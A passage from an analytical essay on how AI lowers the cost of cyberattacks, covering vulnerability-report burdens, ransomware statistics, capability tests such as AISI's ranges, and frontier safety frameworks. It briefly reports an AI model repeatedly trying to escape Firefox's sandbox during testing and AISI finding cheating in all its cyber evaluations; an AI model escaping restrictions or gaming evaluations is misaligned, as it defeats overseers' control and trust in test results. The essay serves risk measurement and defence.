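Its best-documented example is Firefox. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code over two weeks, which led to 112 reports. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two hours per report, checking all 112 costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, not including the cost of fixing it. The bugonomics paper presents this estimate as an illustration, since nobody published the actual hours.

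Mozilla has the resources for this work. It fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, using a system that removes duplicate reports, tracks each flaw and tests the patches. But many open-source projects rely on volunteers who read reports in the evenings and at weekends. Even a false report takes up their time, because they may have to work through unfamiliar code to find out that it is wrong. The bugonomics paper therefore proposes judging AI tools by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time, rather than by the number of flaws they report.

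Organisations that handle reports for the whole industry are struggling too. Beazley Security says NIST, the US standards agency, no longer adds its own analysis to every new CVE. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, paused submissions, citing AI-assisted research. Steven Yu of TrendAI, whose system found the $20 WordPress flaws, told Help Net Security that reviewers can't keep up by hand and will need AI to check reports as well.

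The hundreds of false exploits that followed the October 2026 PHP patches added to this work. A model can write such a file for a few cents. If there were 300 false exploits and each took 45 minutes to check, one team would have needed 225 hours, or almost six working weeks. If 20 companies checked them separately, the total would have been 4,500 hours.

False exploits also make it harder to decide what to patch first, because companies often treat a public exploit as a sign that attacks will come soon. The bugonomics paper cites VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, which counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. But attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of 2025. VulnCheck warns that AI-written proofs of concept increasingly distort how companies assess risk.

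### A lasting gain and a dangerous transition

In the long run, cheap flaw-finding may help defenders most. Software makers can search their software before release, when no attacker has access to it, and they have the complete code, a set of tests and the authority to change the design. The Golden Gate Institute adds that the world spends considerably more on defence than on attack, so tools that systematically search large bodies of code favour the side with more money.

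A design change can make a method of attack fail no matter how often or how cheaply attackers try it. When Mozilla's engineers read the logs of the AI system they had used on Firefox, they found that the model had repeatedly tried to escape the browser's restrictions in a way that an earlier design change had already blocked.

The argument that attackers have the advantage is that they can adopt new tools sooner than defenders. A company has to test an update before installing it everywhere, since a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world. Attackers can try an unreliable new tool on strangers and drop it if it fails. The fastest attackers can also target the slowest defenders. The institute therefore expects rapid change to favour attackers until the technology stabilises, which may not happen.

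Both cases can be right. Suppose a program contains 300 flaws that AI can find, and its maintainers can fix 20 a month. Before AI, researchers reported ten a month and the maintainers kept up. If AI finds all 300 in the first month, the repairs take 15 months, and during that time attackers with the same model can find any flaw not yet fixed. Afterwards the maintainers have only new code to check. A model that finds flaws twice as fast would not shorten the 15 months, but fixing 40 flaws a month would halve them.

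The length of the transition will vary widely between products. A browser that updates itself could complete it quickly, while a machine that no longer receives patches will never complete it.

### Victims, payments and insurance claims

The inference cost of GPT-4's 2024 attempts has dropped by a factor of nearly 12, but no broad measure of harm has grown by anything close to that.

The most common measure is the number of victims that ransomware gangs name on their leak sites. Several companies publish counts, which differ widely. Hinton's *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't* (2026) reports Zscaler's figures, Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports Bitdefender's, and Mynavi News' *日本のランサムウェア被害が約1.6倍に、S2Wが2026年上半期の脅威動向を公開* (2026) reports S2W's.

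| Company that counted | Period | Victims listed | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | April 2025 to March 2026 | 7,366 | −3% |
| Bitdefender | January to June 2026 | 4,641 | +6% |
| S2W | January to June 2026 | 5,984 | +35% |
| Nord Security | July to September 2026 | 2,894 | +50% |
| Comparitech | July to September 2026 | 2,627 | +61% |

Bitdefender's and S2W's victim counts for the same six months differ by more than 1,300, so small changes mean little. The larger increases in the third quarter look real, because several companies recorded them and they coincide with the spread of ARTEX. But the counts are based on the gangs' own claims, and victims had confirmed only 247 (9%) of the 2,627 attacks in Comparitech's count. One gang, DeadLock, published a batch in July that apparently consisted of older cases.

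Security companies also disagree about why ransomware attacks have increased. NCC Group counted 1,049 claimed attacks in October, 23% more than in September, and linked the rise to AI that finds flaws and attack routes quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026). Monthly swings of that size are common, though; Check Point's count fell by 21% between August and September. Nord Security attributes the growth over the year to causes other than AI: gangs recovering from earlier police action, the rivalry between The Gentlemen and Qilin, and the switch from encryption to simple theft, which takes less work per victim. The recovery explanation is doubtful because 2025 was also a record year for victims.

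Attackers' income has not kept pace with the number of victims. By Chainalysis' count, victims rose 50% in 2025 while total payments fell 8%, so income per victim fell 39%. Chainalysis expects later discoveries to raise the 2025 total to $900 million or more. Total payments would then be slightly higher than in 2024, but income per victim would still be about a third lower.

There is no comparable total for 2026 yet. Only 19% of victims paid in the second quarter, a record low, but Coveware's James Finlay warned in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026) that the money reaching criminals could still be growing because those victims paid so much. Multiplying 19% by the average payment of $1.88 million gives about $357,000 per case. In the third quarter just over 20% paid, but the average payment fell to $1.03 million, so the figure per case dropped to just over $205,000. A few law firms account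 for much of the difference.

Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports a similar decline at another company that negotiates with gangs. GuidePoint's cases rose from 18 to 29 between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, but the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to 21%. Total payments fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million. The sample is tiny, with about six payments in the later quarter.

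Insurance figures cover more kinds of harm, but most stop at the end of 2025, before criminals began using ARTEX. US insurers received 20% more cyber claims that year, but the number of policies grew by 33%, so claims per 1,000 policies fell from about 10.7 to 9.6. Premiums hardly grew, so many of the new policies were probably small. Insurers paid out 53% of premiums, up from 48.7%.

The insurer Chubb saw fewer but costlier claims from larger companies in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (2026). The average claim from a large US company doubled, mainly because of lawsuits and interrupted business. Small firms made claims more often, as we would expect from the argument about attacker scarcity, but their average claim in the US fell by 34%, so the total cost to small US firms rose only if they made over 50% more claims.

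The insurer Resilience found no losses from fully autonomous attacks in its claims for the first half of 2026. Deceiving people contributed to 85.3% of losses, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Judson Dressler of Resilience told IT Brew, in *Human error drove cyber losses in H1 2026* (2026), that AI was partly responsible because it makes such deception more convincing. If Dressler is right, AI has so far added more to losses by helping attackers deceive people than by writing exploits.

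Ransom payments also don't measure much of the harm. When Manchester Airports Group reportedly refused to pay, the attackers earned nothing, but the breach still exposed data on about 8.7 million customers. The ten gangs that leaked the most data in Zscaler's figures took 896 terabytes, 276% more than a year earlier, while the number of victims barely changed. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, up 11%. Lower income may eventually discourage criminals, but until it does, victims who refuse to pay still face exposed data and recovery costs.

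## Why tests of the hardest tasks miss this risk

The number of victims depends largely on how many ordinary organisations attackers can afford to attack, but the best-known tests of AI models measure the hardest attack a model can complete. A model passes one of these peak-capability tests if it completes a very difficult task at least some of the time, and cost matters little or not at all. These tests are a reasonable way to find out whether a new danger exists, but they give poor estimates of how many ordinary organisations a criminal could break into with the same model.

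In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a capture-the-flag competition between AI teams and 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the humans. The humans did far better on the final, multi-step challenges. Those final results suggested that AI's peak capability was still behind that of humans, but a small firm with easy flaws had more reason to worry about the 19 challenges the AI teams solved.

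### What a top score leaves out

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, finishing it in three of ten attempts. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) estimated that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500 and concluded that a human expert was cheaper, at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours, which at the same hourly rates would cost $2,500 to $3,800, roughly the same as the model. On either estimate, an attacker who could hire an expert had little financial reason to use the model for this task, which the test result alone does not show because it records only that the model finished the simulation.

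Ten attempts are also too few to measure reliability. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Bowley's figures imply a cost of roughly $900 per run, so the true average cost per success could be from about $1,400 to $13,500.

Very hard tests can also make capable models look harmless. The consulting firm Booz Allen gave nine leading models a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, and all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. All nine scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted. Neither test showed any difference between the models, because the first was too hard and the second too easy. The software around a model can also matter more than its ranking, as the headline indicates.

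A top score also doesn't show how many targets one operator could handle. If an agent needs correcting every few minutes, an operator could run only one or two copies. The operator could run 50 copies of an agent that needs no help, but both agents would get the same score for finishing the task.

Finally, tests of whole attacks can hide progress on single steps. Irregular calls this an "autonomy-first bias". Early cyber risk assessments tested whether a model could carry out an entire intrusion without a person, so a model that completed most of the intrusion and then got stuck counted as a failure. Irregular argues that a model changes the economics of an attack once it consistently speeds up the steps that used to hold attackers back, even if a person still directs the operation.

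Suppose an attack has five stages, each of which takes an expert eight hours. A model completes the first four reliably but always fails at the fifth, so its score for complete attacks is 0%. An expert who leaves the first four stages to the model needs eight hours per attack instead of 40, and can carry out five attacks in a 40-hour week instead of one. Checking the model's work would reduce this gain, but a test that scores only complete attacks would not measure any of it.

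One of Irregular's tests, Spell Bound, covers such a step. The model has to find a flaw in an unusual system for verifying digital signatures, then forge signatures within tight limits on computing power. Until recently, tasks like this separated the leading models from experts. Irregular's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in more detailed testing, but the reasoning in the five-stage example doesn't depend on who presents it.

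AISI partly avoids the problem by recording how far each model gets. It tested the open model Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones" jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. But the agencies also found Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. For the number of attacks, this matters more than the gap with the US models, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and many companies have small, weakly defended systems.

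### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose model A sometimes breaks into the hardest target in a test, and model B never does. A also does better on easy targets, but each of its runs costs 100 times as much as one of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest target | Sometimes succeeds | Never succeeds |
| Success rate on easy targets | 90% | 40% |
| Cost per run | $200 | $2 |
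| Cost per success on easy targets | $222 | $5 |
| Runs for $100,000 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Easy targets compromised for $100,000 | 450 | 20,000 |

Both a peak-capability test and a comparison of success rates on easy targets rank A above B. But a criminal with $100,000 compromises 44 times as many easy targets with B as with A.

This assumes that 50,000 easy targets exist. If there are only 1,000 and B gets one try at each, it compromises 400 of them, fewer than A's 450. With one try per target, B compromises more than A only if there are more than 1,125 targets. If B's failures are due to chance, up to five independent tries at each of the 1,000 targets would compromise about 920 of them for roughly $4,600. If B can't get into the 600 it failed to compromise on the first try, more tries won't help.

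The ranking can also change if people have to supervise the runs. Suppose one operator works 40 hours a week and each run takes ten minutes of attention, which allows 240 runs. A then compromises 216 targets a week and B compromises 96. The operator would pay $48,000 a week for A and $480 for B, so each of A's 120 additional successes costs $396. That is worth paying if the target is a company that might pay a large ransom, but not if it is a home computer.

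The models are invented, but the price gap is realistic. A long test run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about 71 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's prices, which The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* also reports. Because these prices are per run, working out which model gives an attacker more break-ins for the money would also require their success rates on the same ordinary targets.

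### DeepMind's plan to measure falling costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose 2025 paper made the cost-collapse argument, proposed a way to measure how much cheaper AI makes an attack. Their method uses a basket of typical cyberattacks, an idea taken from inflation statistics, which track the price of a basket of goods that households typically buy.

To fill this gap, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and drew on Google's records of other incidents. They chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on how common they are, how much damage they do and how much AI might help attackers.

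The second stage is a bottleneck analysis, which identifies the phases of an attack that take the attacker a lot of time, money or skill. The researchers used detailed timelines of past break-ins and asked experts how demanding each phase of past attacks had been relative to the others.

In the third stage, testers build evaluations for those bottlenecks. These measure how long a model takes compared with a person or an ordinary tool, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and how well it can repeat the task on many targets. The fourth stage combines the measurements into a "cost differential score", which is higher for models that could make attacks much cheaper.

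The paper's main description of the method gives no formula for the score, but a simple price index illustrates the idea. Suppose phishing makes up 70% of a basket of attacks and AI cuts its cost by 50%, while attacks on known flaws make up the other 30% and AI cuts their cost by 80%. The whole basket becomes 59% cheaper. A fixed basket would underestimate the change, because attackers would switch to the attacks that had become cheapest. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore want to keep updating the basket.

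They tried their tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges. The model could issue 30 commands per challenge and solved 11.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (a basic check) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model succeeded on 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, but on only 6.25% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is far behind the models of late 2026.

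The method comes much closer to measuring throughput than a peak-capability test does. But the team reported only success rates and inferred from them where costs might fall. It didn't report how much each solved challenge cost or how many targets one person could attack. The limit of 30 commands also restricts the test to one budget, so it can't show whether a little more spending would have solved many more challenges. Even a complete cost differential score would leave out how many vulnerable targets exist and how quickly defenders respond.

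### How safety frameworks treat scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats a large number of ordinary attacks as a danger. OpenAI's stated concern is a model "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". A model reaches the framework's High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations. The framework's two examples are automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The second example sets no condition on how well defended the target is.

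OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track take cost into account. One requirement is that the outcome could not have been caused with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An old kind of attack can therefore count as a new risk if AI makes it much cheaper.

The Critical level depends on how difficult an attack is, not how much it costs. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened, critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A model that needed $1 million to develop each exploit could be Critical, while one that broke into badly run small firms for $2 each would probably stay at High. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during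 development.

Neither level sets a number for price or volume, so OpenAI has to judge when a bottleneck has gone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, calls the High level vague and objects to the word "automating", because AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates their work. The definition may still cover such a model, since it lists two kinds of automation after the word "including". The post also argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it grows and the developer can then withdraw the model. Withdrawal works only if people have to use the model through its developer, since nobody can withdraw an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

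OpenAI is changing its safety rules. In August 2026, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company still used the existing threshold two weeks later, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a review before each stage from research to release.

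A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers "systemic" risks under Californian and EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a systemic risk means more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. If each of model B's 20,000 break-ins cost the victim $200,000, the total would be $4 billion, but each break-in would be far below the threshold. One campaign against all 20,000 victims might count as a single incident, but attacks by hundreds of unconnected criminals using the same model presumably would not.

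Irregular writes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applies criteria similar to OpenAI's. It describes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as built around "Critical Capability Levels", which concern how far attackers could use a model for operations with severe consequences. These short summaries are weak evidence of how either company treats scale, because Irregular's summary of OpenAI's High level leaves out the language about scaling. It describes that level as zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or help with stealthy intrusions.

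Halstead and Righetti (2026) write in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that companies design such policies for especially severe or catastrophic risks, though companies also try to manage smaller ones. Many moderate attacks can add up to a catastrophe, but a company that assesses the worst single attack a model could enable may miss this.

### In defence of testing the hardest tasks

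One argument for peak-capability tests is that a model able to do the hardest task can usually do easy ones cheaply. Good evidence supports this. Newer models often solve the same task with fewer tokens, and models that get further on hard attacks tend to be more reliable on simple ones. GPT-6 Astra solved a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had. In the same tests, Irregular found that its average success on single tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also need hard tasks because a model that already solves every easy task can't score any higher on them.

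Peak results also provide earlier warning than results from the models attackers now use most, which show only what is already possible. Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so a new result from a closed model gives defenders some notice of what attackers may soon be able to download.

For some kinds of harm, a rare success is enough. An attacker who needs one exploit for a destructive worm may not care whether it costs $100 or $100,000, or whether the model failed 50 times first. Governments would want to know about a model that could occasionally produce such an exploit, even if it were useless for ordinary crime.

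But a model that does well on the hardest tasks won't necessarily do well on all easier ones. AISI calls its time horizons "inexact predictors" because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. Improvement can also be uneven. Irregular found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but almost the same at evading detection, succeeding 52% of the time compared with Sol's 51%. Success on the hardest tasks is therefore a good reason to expect cheaper ordinary attacks, but it can't show whether their cost has fallen by a tenth or by a factor of 50.

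### What AISI's hardest range measured

A single test can measure both a model's peak capability and its cost. Zero Energy, the hardened range that the two Astra models took over in December 2026, imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps. The agent is told only to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

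The figures in the table come from Help Net Security and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median cost | No successes | $429 | $168 |
| Median time | No successes | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |

The two Astra models are equal by the peak measure, and the difference between them appears only in cost and time. The newer model can carry out about 2.6 times as many attacks of this kind for the same money. Running without a break, one copy could finish about 11 such networks a week, compared with four for its predecessor. These estimates are rough because AISI published medians, and budgeting requires the average cost.

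Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. Costs also varied. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost.

The $168 applies only under the conditions of the test. AISI left out active defenders, disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows' built-in protections. The systems also lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards, though they did have automated protection. An error in the router's settings gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. The $168 therefore leaves out the cost of part of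 the break-in and any cost of being noticed.

Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI expects better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

Haigh considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. Estimating the number of attacks requires knowing the size of that share, which a test on one unusually well-protected network can't measure. AISI could estimate it better by running the same agents on a dozen networks that resemble those of ordinary companies. It plans to test Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, which would at least give separate results for the break-in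 and the later steps.

### From a test score to expected damage

Estimating harm takes more than a price per break-in. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), show how to get from a capability to expected damage for one kind of attack, worms that destroy or encrypt data.

The main bottleneck for a worm of this type is what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, one that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without any action by a user. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both attacks followed within two months, which suggests that other attackers had lacked such an exploit until then. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya $10 billion, and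 think that modest changes to the code could have raised the damage to around $100 billion.

They then define a test result precisely enough to connect it to harm. In their scenario, a study finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. This result specifies who uses the model, what share of them succeed and how long it takes. A list of the hardest tasks a model has solved would show none of these.

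The last step is to combine the number of capable attackers with their willingness to attack and the damage they would cause. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 hackers have the necessary background and AI makes 500 of them capable. If one in 1,000 of those 500 releases a worm in a given year, there would be one worm every two years on average. At an average of $2 billion per worm, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If one in 100 were willing, the expected damage would be $10 billion a year, so the same test score can lead to very different risk estimates.

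The GovAI researchers asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters for their own estimates. The median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled in the scenario with an open model and no safeguards. Under the risk model, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 participants, and they disagreed most about how willing governments would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

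The survey began before Claude Mythos appeared. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. The researchers now consider both dates conservative. The emphasis on peak capability also makes sense for worms, because one very good exploit can cause most of the damage.

Any estimate of the damage from ordinary break-ins has to start with cost. If 100 criminals each spend $5,000 a year on agents and a break-in costs $50, they can carry out 10,000 break-ins. If 5% of those lead to a loss of $200,000, the yearly damage is $100 million. Halving the cost of a break-in would double the damage only if the criminals could also handle twice as many negotiations and payments, so researchers would need evidence about those steps as well as the test result.

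### What a report on a model should state

A report on a model's hacking ability would be much more useful for estimating the number of attacks if it included the four measures below.

| Measure | What testers would record | What it helps estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success at several levels of difficulty | All spending at each level, including failures, divided by successes | Which organisations become worth attacking |
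| Success at fixed budgets | Share of targets compromised for $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 each | How many break-ins a given sum buys |
| Human minutes per target | Time people spend choosing targets, instructing the agent and checking its work | How many targets one operator can handle |
| Detectability | Alarms the agent sets off, and the time between the first alarm and its goal | Which defenders could still stop it |

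The difficulty levels should include ordinary systems. A simple set might be a server with a default password, a small office network with missing patches, a well-maintained company network and a hardened network like Zero Energy. The dental wholesaler would learn far more about its own risk from the first two than from the last.

AISI already held the budget at 2.5 million tokens and required 80% reliability when it estimated how quickly time horizons were growing, Help Net Security reported. Testers could do the same with several budgets in dollars. They should also give the date and the price per token, because a cost in dollars can be out of date within months.

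The cost measures needn't be expensive to collect, since testers already have the bills and records of their runs. A hundred runs at $5 each would cost $500, while 12 runs on Zero Energy at the median price cost about $2,000. AISI's tool optstop can reduce costs by continuing a test only where the results are still uncertain. Testers also have to check how an agent succeeded, because a trick that works only in the test environment would make real attacks look cheaper than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

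Measuring human minutes and detectability would take more work. An expert may need two minutes to correct an agent where a novice needs an hour, so testers should include both. Measuring detectability requires realistic alarms and, ideally, defenders who respond to them. AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise agents for setting off alerts.

Testers should run all four measures on cheap open models as well as the newest closed ones. Attackers may choose a model that ranks tenth on the hardest tasks if it is the cheapest that can break into an ordinary company's network.
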